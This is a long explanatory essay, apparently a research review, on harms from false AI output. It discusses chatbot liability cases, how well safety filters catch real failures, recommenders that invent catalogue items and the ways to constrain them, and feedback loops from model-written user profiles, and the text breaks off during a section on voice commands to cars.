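Pak'nSave and OpenAI both told users, in effect, to check the output themselves. Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

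Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused him a loss. The tribunal found that the airline owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a customer. It therefore had to take reasonable care to give customers accurate information.

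Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The airline also argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal answered that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what bereavement tickets would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

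The decision in the Air Canada case doesn't establish that the chatbot used a language model, though writers on AI often cite the case as a language-model failure. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, when many customer-service bots used scripted answers. The type of chatbot makes little difference to the legal reasoning, because the tribunal treated the chatbot's answer like any other part of the company's website.

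The ruling has other limits. The tribunal did not say what precautions would have amounted to reasonable care. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so a company with clear terms might do better. National Magazine doubted that a small-claims ruling would settle the law on companies' liability for AI.

Later cases have reached higher courts. On June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results. Heaton (2026) explains in *You can't blame the AI* that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, a connection that appeared in none of the cited sources. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google said it planned to appeal, according to the Texas Guardian's *German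 court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*.

In July 2026 a US court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that Google is liable.

Both Google cases concern people whom the AI described falsely. Moffatt, a customer who acted on bad advice, is much closer to someone who follows a recipe or an itinerary. A customer must also show that relying on the advice was reasonable, which would be easy for a visitor to Weldborough but very hard for someone who had typed "bleach" into a recipe generator.

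Security guidance divides the work of preventing harm from false output between the company and the user. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* (2025), from a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, defines misinformation as false or misleading output that appears credible, and overreliance as trusting such output too much and failing to verify it. Some of its eight recommended measures are meant to make users more careful, such as labelling AI content, explaining its limits and training people to check it. Others change the system, such as supplying the model with trusted records or validating important outputs automatically.

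OWASP does not rank these measures or assess how well each one works. The incidents suggest prioritizing changes to the system wherever the company has facts that the user lacks. Air Canada knew its refund policy, and Pak'nSave knew which of its products were food. The bromide case is harder because a general chatbot has no comparable list of acceptable answers and can't detect what the user intends to do.

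### What existing filters would have caught

Many companies use filters to detect unsafe content in their chatbots' conversations. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such filters would have handled real failures. The team, from the AI testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which most or all of the conversation was public. Misinformation and fabrication was the most common hazard, at more than a third of incidents. Replies that didn't fit the conversation and cases where a user got the system to break its rules came next, at about 10% each.

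Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical faults. Pak'nSave blamed a few people for misusing its tool, an explanation that would fit only a minority of these incidents. The operator made no change to the system in 69% of cases, and 12% ended in a complete shutdown.

To test the filters, the team wrote a corrected version of each conversation, in which the chatbot behaved acceptably. A good filter should flag all 68 originals and none of the corrected versions. The team tried ten filtering systems and, for comparison, three general-purpose language models told to look for the hazards in the study.

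| System | Failures flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
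| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

LLM Guard caught the most failures of any filter, but it also flagged about half of the acceptable conversations. The paper reports a 40% false positive rate for LLM Guard, though that figure is actually the share of its alarms that were false. Azure's filter raised almost no false alarms but missed just over half of the failures.

The general-purpose models did much better, though the test favoured them. Their instructions listed the same hazard categories that the team used to label the incidents, and GPT-4o had written the first drafts of the corrected conversations. Some of the specialised filters also had an advantage, because a flag on the user's message counted as a detection even if the filter did not flag the chatbot's answer. All these systems date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

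The collection is also small and comes from public reports, which over-represent embarrassing or amusing failures. It covers harm to the company that runs the chatbot, and nearly 90% of that harm was damage to reputation. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often users get hurt. They also don't show how many of the misinformation cases each filter caught.

Le Jeune and colleagues explain that misinformation is difficult for these filters to catch because they have no reliable source to check an answer against. A filter could have detected bleach in a drink recipe from the words alone. The Air Canada reply was polite and plausible and contained nothing that a general safety filter would look for, so the software would have needed the airline's refund policy to reject it.

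## Recommenders that name items that do not exist

A shop can check product recommendations against a complete list of what it sells, whereas a general safety filter has no comparable list. A language model that writes product names freely will still name some that are not on the shop's list, either because the products don't exist or because the shop doesn't stock them.

### Writing titles from memory

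Titles follow patterns, so a model writing from memory can assemble a convincing one from familiar parts. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent academic papers on a marketing technique. The reply gave four authors, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers for an article that does not exist.

How often this happens depends heavily on the catalogue. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) gave four language models the last 30 items in a user's history and asked for ten recommendations. Depending on the model, 0.6% to 2.7% of recommendations fell outside a catalogue of 62,423 films, 11.6% to 38.7% outside one of local businesses, and 49.3% to 61.0% outside one of 890,874 toys and games. Ravikumar suggests that the models have memorised film titles, which appear across the web, but not toy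 names, which rarely appear outside retail pages.

Asking the models how sure they were did not help. Their average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of recommendations that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Discarding low-confidence items changed the error rate by at most 1.65 percentage points. None of the models could search the catalogue, so these rates do not apply to an assistant that looks products up first.

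### Replacing an invented title with the nearest real one

One fix is to look up the titles that the model writes, but exact matching is too strict for this. It found only about half of the items that a human annotator found in Ravikumar's catalogues, because a model may write "Se7en" for a film listed as "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)".

Looser matching makes the opposite error and accepts titles that are not in the catalogue. One common rule compares the words in two titles and gives a perfect score if all the words of one appear in the other. A catalogue entry called "Train Set" would match "Wooden Train Set with Working Crane", even if they are different toys. In a hand-checked sample of toy recommendations, the rule matched 93.8% to catalogue entries, whereas the annotator found 48.9% in the catalogue. Ravikumar was using the rule to count errors, but a shop that used it to correct titles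 would show customers the wrong toy for at least 44.9% of recommendations. *BanglaShop-CRS* (2026), a collection of shopping conversations in Bangla, still uses a loose rule, accepting a similarity score of 85 out of 100 when stricter tests find no match.

Another method compares meanings instead of words. *A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIGRec, which converts the title the model writes into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and recommends the catalogue item with the closest embedding. The paper gives "Iron Man (Sichuan dialect)" as an example of a film that does not exist. BIGRec would replace it with a real film, perhaps the ordinary *Iron Man*, which would not help a user who wanted the dialect.

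Matching the model's output to the closest catalogue item always returns a real product, however poor the match. The customer sees only the substitute and cannot tell that the model wrote something else. Libraries have the same problem when software assigns subject headings. In *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset* (2026), a language model suggested "Spoofing" for a book on airborne radar. The official list of headings did not contain that term, and the matching step attached a wrong heading instead of reporting a failure.

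*LLM4Rail* (2025), a design for recommending food on trains, adds a second step in which a language model checks for matches irrelevant to the original suggestion. This should catch some bad substitutions, but the check isn't independent if the same model also made the suggestion. A simple addition would be a limit on the distance between the suggestion and its match, beyond which the system shows nothing or asks the customer to choose.

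### RecLM's three ways of tying output to real items

*Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RecLM, a system designed to prevent invented items instead of correcting them afterwards. RecLM has three versions, all based on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Training teaches the model to write an opening marker before naming an item and a closing marker after it. The model writes freely outside the markers, and the three versions differ in how they handle the text between them.

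**Retrieval by embedding.** The system computes an embedding for every item from its title, description and category. When the model writes the opening marker, a small additional network converts the model's internal state into an embedding of the same kind. The software then finds the item with the nearest embedding and inserts its title. Unlike in BIGRec, the model never writes a title, so there is no invented name to replace. The choice can still be poor if the network's embeddings are not well aligned with the item embeddings.

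**Constrained titles.** The model writes an item's title, but at each step the software allows only tokens that continue a title in the catalogue. A separate model first shortens and clarifies the catalogue's titles. For instance, "SwimWays Toypedo Revolution - Colors May Vary" becomes "SwimWays Toypedo Dive Toy".

**Item identifiers.** Each item gets a sequence of four codes, and the model writes these codes instead of a title. To create them, the software finds the closest match to the item's embedding among 256 standard patterns, and that pattern gives the first code. It then subtracts the pattern, matches the remainder against a second set of 256, and repeats the process until it has four codes. Similar items therefore tend to share their first codes. Four codes allow about 4.3 billion combinations, far more than the number of items in any of the catalogues, so most combinations match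 no item. The software therefore has to restrict this version to real items too.

Liao and colleagues tested the versions on 11,726 computer games from the Steam store, 34,452 films and television programmes from Amazon, and 49,985 Amazon toys, with 10,000 users for each catalogue. They hid the last item in each user's history and asked for ten recommendations. The hit rate is the share of users whose hidden item was among the ten. They compared the versions with SASRec, an older recommender with no language model, and LC-Rec, an earlier system that uses item identifiers.

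Each cell gives the hit rate, followed by the share of recommendations outside the catalogue.

| System | Games | Films | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, writing freely | 3.8% / 16.1% | 0.5% / 61.2% | 0.3% / 89.6% |
| Llama3, writing freely | 2.3% / 15.3% | 0.5% / 52.5% | 0.4% / 91.0% |
| Llama3, constrained but not retrained | 2.6% / 2.6% | 2.5% / 11.9% | 3.5% / 4.2% |
| BIGRec | 4.0% / 0% | 8.6% / 0% | 4.1% / 0% |
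| SASRec | 6.9% / none possible | 15.1% / none possible | 5.9% / none possible |
| LC-Rec | 7.3% / 0% | 16.1% / 0% | 7.9% / 0% |
| RecLM, retrieval | 6.0% / 0% | 11.5% / 0% | 6.0% / 0% |
| RecLM, constrained titles | 8.7% / 0% | 14.7% / 0% | 6.6% / 0% |
| RecLM, item identifiers | 7.3% / 0% | 17.0% / 0% | 7.1% / 0% |

All three versions of RecLM eliminated out-of-catalogue items, but none had the highest hit rate in every category. The constrained-title version did best for games, the identifier version for films, and LC-Rec for toys. SASRec, which can't invent items, beat the retrieval version on games and films. A system can avoid inventing items and still recommend the wrong ones. BIGRec also recommended no out-of-catalogue items, but its hit rates were only about half to two thirds of those of the constrained-title version.

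Constraining the output doesn't have to reduce accuracy. For toys, 36% of the recommendations from a retrained model without the constraint were outside the catalogue, and 35% were repeats. Adding the constraint removed both problems and raised the hit rate from 4.0% to 5.8%, probably because invalid or repeated items took up fewer of the ten places. RecLM avoids repeats by counting how often the model has used each title and blocking those it has used up. Without such a counter, the benefit is smaller. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, ran the same trained film recommender with and without a constraint. The constraint cut out-of-catalogue items from 2.08% to zero, but repeats rose from 3.12% to 4.86%. The hit rate barely changed, from 7.47% to 7.43%.

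The constraint slowed RecLM's text generation by only about 5% for games and films and 8% for toys, which have the longest titles. Preparing a catalogue of a million titles took 30 seconds. Retraining did more harm because it weakened the model's other abilities, which matter if an assistant also has to hold a conversation or do arithmetic. On a set of school-level maths problems, the original Llama3 got 78% right and the constrained-title version about 77%. The identifier version fell to between 68% and 74%, and the retrieval version to 72%, 50% or 34%, depending on the catalogue.

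Rewriting the titles can also introduce errors. In one of Liao and colleagues' examples, the film "Batman: Bad Blood" became "Batman: Dark Knight Down". The constraint then lets the model write only the false title. A shop can avoid this by linking each rewritten title to its product number and displaying the original. It could also skip the rewriting, since rewriting raised the hit rate by less than one percentage point for each catalogue.

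### Following one title through a prefix tree

The constrained versions store the catalogue in a prefix tree, in which titles that begin the same way share a path. Suppose a toy shop sells only three products, and each word is one token:

```
start ── Magnetic ── Darts ── end
  └───── Wooden ──── Puzzle ── end
            └─────── Train ── Set ── end
```

At each step the software looks up the set A of tokens that continue a path in the tree. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to 1:

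p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w), summing over every token w in A

Here p(v) is the model's original probability for an allowed token v, and p′(v) is the new one.

A parent asks for a present for a three-year-old who loves trains. With made-up probabilities, the model might proceed like this:

| Title so far | Model's probabilities | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Wooden 0.40, Toy 0.30, Magnetic 0.10, others 0.20 | Wooden 0.80, Magnetic 0.20 |
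| Wooden | Train 0.45, Railway 0.40, Puzzle 0.05, others 0.10 | Train 0.90, Puzzle 0.10 |
| Wooden Train | Set 0.70, Track 0.20, others 0.10 | Set 1.00 |
| Wooden Train Set | closing marker 0.60, "with" 0.30, others 0.10 | closing marker 1.00 |

The chance of ending up with "Wooden Train Set", a good recommendation, is 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. The constraint prevents the model from writing "Wooden Railway", which the shop doesn't sell, or adding "with Working Crane" to the end.

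### When every good continuation is forbidden

Another parent wants a building toy for a three-year-old. The model's most probable answer is "Magnetic Tiles", which this shop doesn't sell. For the first word, the model gives "Magnetic" a probability of 0.60 and "Wooden" 0.20, which the constraint rescales to 0.75 and 0.25. If "Magnetic" is drawn, the model gives "Tiles" 0.95 and "Darts" only 0.001 for the second word, but the tree allows only "Darts", so its probability becomes 1. The shop therefore has a 75% chance of recommending "Magnetic Darts" for a three-year-old.

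Without the constraint, the probability of "Magnetic Darts" is only 0.60 × 0.001, or 0.0006. If "Puzzle" has a probability of 0.30 after "Wooden", and "Train" has 0.10, the probability of "Wooden Puzzle" is 0.06, a hundred times as high. Under the constraint, the darts are four times as likely as the puzzle (0.75 against about 0.19). This happens because the model chooses "Magnetic" before the tree rules out every sensible continuation, and renormalising then raises the probability of "Darts" from 0.001 to 1.

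Beam search can avoid this problem because it keeps several partial titles at once and ranks them by their total probability. If it uses the model's original probabilities, the puzzle scores 0.06 and ranks well above the darts. If it renormalises before ranking, the darts still rank higher. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGR*, compared the two methods on a film catalogue and found that 99.9% of the recommended items were the same. They explain that a trained model already gives nearly all its probability to valid tokens in the early steps. My example is therefore an extreme case for a model that has been trained well on its catalogue.

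The trap is more likely to matter when the tree contains only some of the items the model learned, such as those in stock today.

Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that case in *Vectorizing the Trie*. They trained a model on Amazon beauty products, leaving out the newest 2%, and then restricted it to recommending only products from that 2%. Its first choice was usually wrong, but it was right 4.29% of the time, compared with 0.42% for random guessing within the same set.

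The wording of titles also affects how the tree influences which item is chosen. Goksu and colleagues compared "The Matrix (1999)" with the catalogue's original form, "Matrix, The (1999)". With "The" moved to the front, 18.4% of all films started with the same token. The original form had a higher hit rate, 12.47% against 10.67%, and led to a wider range of recommendations. The tree may not fully explain the difference, because the change also altered the training text.

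### In stock, suitable and truthfully described

The constraint guarantees that any item named between the markers was in the catalogue when the software built the tree. It does not guarantee that the item is in stock, suits the request, is safe for this customer or has the qualities described in the rest of the reply. It also does not cover products named outside the markers, which is probably why Llama3 still named out-of-catalogue items when Liao and colleagues constrained it without retraining. In a separate test with toys, Llama3 wrote the required ten opening markers in only 40% of its replies.

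Stock is the easiest of these to deal with, because the software can build the tree from available items only. Su and colleagues similarly limited a YouTube recommender to about 20 million videos uploaded in the previous seven days. Every recommendation met the limit, and views of such videos rose by 5.1%. The check added 0.033 milliseconds per step, or 0.25% of the model's running time. Filtering afterwards would be simpler, but the model might produce only older videos, leaving nothing to show. A shop would still need to confirm stock at checkout, since an item can sell out after the software builds the tree.

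The same method works for any property that the catalogue records, such as price or age range. For a customer with a nut allergy, the tree could include only dishes whose records confirm that they contain no nuts, which should also exclude any dish with a blank allergen field. This works only if the records are correct, the customer has mentioned the allergy and the system has recorded it.

Once invented items are rare, most of the remaining errors are real products that don't fit the query. *RPTune* (2026) examined a catalogue search system's answers to 700 queries across seven merchants, with each query attempted ten times. Invalid or out-of-catalogue identifiers made up only 0.1% of the failed attempts. The usual wrong answer was a close substitute that differed from the right product in a detail the catalogue records barely distinguished. A prefix tree can't prevent these errors, because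 it contains both products.

Even when a recommended item exists, its description needs a separate check. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested six systems that explain why a user would like a product. They used a language model to break users' reviews into single statements, such as "the material feels cheap", and checked how many of the statements in each generated explanation the user's review supported. On average, the reviews supported 4% to 33% of the statements, depending on the system and type of product. The same systems scored 0.81 to 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of text similarity, so that measure barely reflected the unsupported statements.

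These figures don't mean that at least two thirds of the statements were false, because a generated explanation may correctly mention a sweater's colour when the reviewer wrote only about the fit. A shop would do better to check explanations against the product record than against one customer's review. The systems were also small and old by current standards. Unsupported statements matter because, as *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes, an explanation can persuade people to accept a recommendation even when it isn't factual.

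A hit rate measures none of this, so researchers have proposed broader evaluations. Jiang, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Utility*, added four measures to the usual ones, including the share of invented items and the effect of the order in which a model sees the candidates. Language models tended to favour items near the top of the list, even when the instructions said the order was random. Deldjoo and colleagues propose testing whole conversations and scoring them for relevance, factual accuracy, bias and compliance with the operator's policies. They want such tests to catch failures like recommending a horror film to someone who said earlier that they hate horror, but they report no test results. Wang and colleagues find that evaluation methods in the field are still fragmented, which makes results hard to compare.

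Additional measures are useful only if they are reported separately. *Omni-SID* (2026) counts invalid items, duplicates and items the user has already seen separately, and treats any place left empty as a miss. If a recommender returns six good items and four invalid ones, its score falls, and its developers can see that the catalogue constraint has failed. They could not tell from a single combined error rate whether to repair the tree, block repeats or update the user's history.

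## Recommenders that learn from their own errors

Recommenders retrain regularly on their own records, so an error the system stores can last much longer than one that misleads a single customer once, such as a product the model invents in a reply. Suppose a system wrongly notes that a user likes horror films. It recommends horror films, the user eventually watches one, and the record then seems to confirm the note.

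*Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) examines unintended harms that arise inside a recommendation pipeline. The researchers, who work at Pinterest, point out that a platform can't observe what a user wants, so it infers preferences from searches and past behaviour. It may use the same inferences to estimate how useful its recommendations were. A wrong inference can therefore distort both the recommendation and the platform's measure of success. The researchers also cite an experiment in which a language-model recommender tended to suggest cheaper restaurants when given names associated with Black people.

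### The EchoTrace loop

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Echoes in the Loop*, built a simulation called EchoTrace to follow such errors through repeated retraining. They split records of real behaviour at a cut-off date. The earlier records train the recommender, and the later ones show when each user was active and how much they consumed. The simulation divides the later time into five equal periods and repeats three steps in each:

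1. The system recommends items to every user who was active in that period.
2. The simulation records recommended items as if the user had consumed them.
3. The system retrains on the original data plus everything recorded so far.

A mixing coefficient, α, sets the share of new records that comes from recommendations. If someone watched 20 films in a period, α = 1 replaces all 20 with recommended films, while α = 0.5 replaces only ten. The main experiments use α = 1, which Park and colleagues call a stress test and not a realistic deployment, since nobody consumes everything a system recommends.

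They tested three systems that use language models for different jobs. Cold-Item Aug uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to make up interactions between users and items that have no history yet, then adds them to a conventional recommender's training data. LLMRec uses GPT-4o to write profiles of users and items. A-LLMRec uses OPT-6.7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2022, to produce the recommendations.

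The data came from the film-rating site MovieLens, Amazon's book section and the review site Yelp. The last row of the table shows the share of A-LLMRec's recommendations that were not in the catalogue.

| | MovieLens | Amazon Books | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the loop | 1,143 | 31,445 | 9,102 |
| Items in the catalogue | 3,693 | 25,882 | 11,233 |
| Real interactions at the start | 800,167 | 473,266 | 80,217 |
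| Recommendations made | 104,540 | 440,917 | 52,027 |
| Invented items | 4.07% | 7.40% | 13.14% |

The invented items included a film called "Golden Boy, The (1986)" and a restaurant called "BistroChili's". Restricting the output to titles in the catalogue would have prevented these errors. User profiles are harder to restrict, because no catalogue lists what is true of each user.

### Fabrication and inconsistency

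EchoTrace has two error measures. The first, for fabrication, is

1 − |G ∩ T| / |G|

where G is the set of things the model generated and T is the set of true or valid ones. If a model recommends ten films and nine are in the catalogue, the rate is 1 − 9/10, or 10%. If it infers the occupations of four users and gets one right, the rate is 75%.

The second measure is the inconsistency rate, the share of cases in which the model gives different answers when run twice on the same input. If the model infers the ages of five users twice and gives a different age for one of them the second time, the rate is 20%.

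On MovieLens, where users had stated their occupation, age and gender, LLMRec's profiles often contradicted them:

| Attribute | Wrong | Different on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 93.16% | 15.38% |
| Age | 73.68% | 21.09% |
| Gender | 25.35% | 1.68% |

The model must have repeated the same wrong occupation for at least three quarters of users. Comparing two runs would therefore miss most of these errors, just as it misses a wrong date that a model gives twice. The second run would also double the cost of writing the profiles, which was $13.80 per period for MovieLens and $122.40 for Amazon Books.

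GPT-4o did slightly better than a simple baseline on gender and worse on age and occupation. In the full MovieLens collection, about 72% of people are men, 35% are aged 25 to 34 and 13% are students. A program that labeled every user a male student aged 25 to 34 would be wrong about gender for 28% of them, age for 65% and occupation for 87%.

Part of the occupation figure may come from mismatched labels. GPT-4o described many users as film critics, but MovieLens's fixed list of occupations doesn't include film critic, so the label counts as an error even for someone who does review films. Still, a list of films is weak evidence of a person's job, and "unknown" would have been the right answer for most users.

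Park and colleagues also tried two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B, for generating content such as profiles. The same kinds of error appeared, including "blue-collar worker" and "film enthusiast" as occupations, so the profile errors are not limited to GPT-4o. However, they did not replace OPT-6.7B in this test, so the rates of invented items come from one old model. A current model would probably invent fewer.

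### What changed over five periods

The profile errors persisted but hardly grew. Over the five periods, the error rate rose from 73.68% to 73.83% for age and from 25.35% to 25.57% for gender, and stayed at about 93% for occupation. The share of MovieLens users whom the profiles described as male rose from 85.9% to 86.8%. Gender answers differ for 1.68% of users even between identical runs, so changes this small could easily be chance. The error rates probably stayed level because retraining updates the recommender but not GPT-4o.

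On all three datasets, LLMRec and Cold-Item Aug recommended more popular items than users had actually chosen, and the gap widened over time. A-LLMRec also became less accurate. On MovieLens, its recall (the share of the items users actually chose that it recommended) fell by up to 6.19%.

A recommender stores each user as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Park and colleagues sorted these points into two groups by their positions in the final period, then traced the same users back through the earlier periods. For A-LLMRec on MovieLens, the distance between the centres of the two groups rose from 3.73 to 9.29. The same loop with LightGCN, a conventional recommender without a language model, produced much weaker separation or no systematic trend.

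This is weaker evidence of polarisation than it appears. The method groups users by where they end up, so even random drift would look like growing separation. LightGCN went through the same procedure, so the grouping can't easily explain the whole difference. Retraining can also increase distances by spreading all the points out, and the distance between two centres doesn't show whether that happened.

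The two A-LLMRec groups had nearly identical tastes in genre and received a similar mix of popular and obscure films. LightGCN's two groups differed in both respects. Something in A-LLMRec's representation of users changed a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show that the two groups saw different kinds of film.

Park and colleagues suspect that the system was increasingly relying on its own earlier output. To test this, they measured attention, the weight a language model gives to each part of its input. For 86% to 92% of users, the most heavily weighted item in their history was one the system had recommended. But with α = 1, every new item in a user's history is a recommendation. A model that concentrated on recent items would produce a similar figure, so the result doesn't show that recommended items get extra weight.

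### Keeping half of the real behaviour

With α = 0.5, the bias and the hallucinations remained but were generally weaker. The share of users whose most heavily weighted item was generated fell to between 45% and 65%, about what would be expected if an item's source made no difference.

A-LLMRec's recall on MovieLens rose by 23.74% between the first and last periods, instead of falling. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the real half of the data recorded people's recent choices. The result supports collecting behaviour that the recommender did not produce, but it doesn't identify a safe proportion of such data, because Park and colleagues tried only two values of α.

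*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates Amazon purchases and music listening. Each user picks from the recommended list with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently. Individual users' consumption became less varied over time with every recommender tested. The probability of following recommendations mainly affected how varied consumption was at the start. All the recommenders were conventional, so a feedback loop can narrow people's choices without a language model.

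A language model may not make the narrowing worse either. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated 15 rounds in which each user chose one of five recommended products and the system then retrained. They compared two conventional recommenders with two that generate item codes, one of them based on a language model. They measured the average overlap between two users' lists, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of items on either list. For office products, overlap ended at 0.223 and 0.138 for the conventional systems and 0.108 and 0.064 for the generative ones, so the generative systems kept users' recommendations more distinct. The advantage was less clear for toys, where the system based on a language model ended at 0.057, slightly above both conventional ones.

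These results don't contradict EchoTrace, because a generator of item codes doesn't write profiles that state someone's occupation as fact. The simulated users in this experiment were also language models, which may not choose as people would.

### Profiles in real services

Model-written profiles already influence what people watch. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system tested live on a video platform with billions of users. A small version of Gemini reads the titles of videos a person has watched and writes short descriptions of their interests and of new topics they might like. The system stores these descriptions and uses them to find videos on later visits. What the person then watches becomes input for the next profile.

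This loop is much milder than EchoTrace's because people choose what to watch, the system leaves out videos they have complained about, and the profile describes interests instead of personal attributes such as gender. In a survey of thousands of users, over 80% said the label described their viewing very or extremely closely. They judged a label for only three videos they remembered watching, which is a much easier test than judging a description of the whole person. The errors they reported were mostly missing interests, interests based on a few stray views, outdated interests and repetition.

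A separate classifier checks each new profile for unsafe or sensitive text. If it finds any, the system keeps the previous profile, a sensible fallback that has almost no downside for the user. But the classifier doesn't check whether a profile is true, so an outdated interest in wedding videos would pass. In a test lasting more than 30 days, the profiles raised watch time by 0.04%. The test did not measure whether wrong interests became entrenched.

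For *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), Sguerra, Epure and colleagues asked 64 employees of the music service Deezer to rate profiles of their musical taste written by three language models. Participants rated their own profiles higher than other people's, so the profiles reflected some of their actual taste. Some complained that their profiles mentioned tracks that don't exist, or that playing one song many times had added a genre they disliked. Profiles containing more rap also got lower ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in taste, so such errors may affect some listeners more than others.

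Once a company has a profile of a user, it may want to use that profile to evaluate recommendations. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested this with 47 podcast listeners. For 17% of episodes, the model judged that the episode matched the listener's interests but the listener disagreed. Because the model relies on the profile to judge episodes, it can't independently check the profile.

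### Labels, limits and audits

EchoTrace diagnoses the problem, and Park and colleagues leave the testing of remedies to future work. Their results still suggest some precautions.

The first is to label stored data by its source, so that software can distinguish what a user said, what the user did after seeing a recommendation, what the user did without seeing one, and what a model inferred. Labels change nothing by themselves, but a company needs them to exclude generated data or measure how much it has. None of these studies measured the effect of labels alone.

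Once the data are labelled, a company can keep the generated part out of training or limit its share. EchoTrace comes closest to testing a limit in its half-human setting. Research on *model collapse*, the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on generated data, offers more support. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises two of its main findings: indiscriminate training on generated data makes rare cases disappear, and models can avoid collapse if the generated data are added to the real data instead of replacing them. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) adds that the human share must be large enough. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) proves that, for one type of model, a constant share of real data is enough for training to converge.

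These results concern models that generate text or images and may not apply to recommenders. EchoTrace kept all its original data throughout, as this research recommends, but A-LLMRec's accuracy still fell when α was 1.

A limit on generated records would be safer if companies applied it to each user rather than to the whole dataset. If the simulation recorded every recommendation in the first table, generated records would make up about 48% of the final training data for Amazon and 39% for Yelp, but only 12% for MovieLens. A 15% limit on the whole dataset would therefore never have taken effect on MovieLens, even though its generated records all belonged to 1,143 people, with an average of about 91 each.

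Excluding everything that a recommender influenced would go too far, because people often like what it suggests. In Google's live test, viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch a video chosen from the model's new topics than one chosen from its summary of their existing interests. It makes sense to keep clicks on such videos, perhaps with less weight, because they are real evidence of interest, and to exclude interactions that GPT-4o made up unless something has checked them. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites research showing that such checks can prevent collapse even when the generator is imperfect, though again not in a recommender.

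The third precaution is to audit profiles against attributes that users have stated themselves. EchoTrace did this with MovieLens records and found errors. Nobody in these studies removed the bad fields and measured whether recommendations improved. Removing them still seems worthwhile, since occupation guesses that are wrong nine times in ten are unlikely to help choose a film. Rejecting only the occupations that aren't on the official list would catch "film critic" but not a nurse labelled as a lawyer.

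An audit like this can't cover tastes, which matter most for recommendations, because there is usually no stated answer to check them against. Showing people their profiles and letting them correct mistakes would help. But at Deezer, the profiles that people rated highly led to only slightly better recommendations, so a company would need to test the recommendations separately.

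## Voice commands to a car passed through a language model

On February 25, 2026, a driver in China asked a Lynk & Co car to turn off its reading lights, and the car turned off its headlights, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). The Drive's *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* says the car was on a highway at night. Attempts to turn the lights back on failed, Global Times reports, and the car hit a guardrail.

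None of these reports mentions a language model, so the crash is evidence about voice control in general. Some research cars do pass spoken commands through a language model. One such system is Purdue University's Talk2Drive, whose code anyone can download and run.

### From speech to a driving command

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, installed Talk2Drive in a Lexus that already had self-driving software. It handles a command in four steps:

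1. Whisper, a speech recognition program, turns the driver's words into text.
2. The system sends the text to a language model in the cloud, along with the car's speed, the speed limit, the weather and the positions of nearby vehicles.
3. The model writes a short script, for example one that sets a target speed of 40 km/h.
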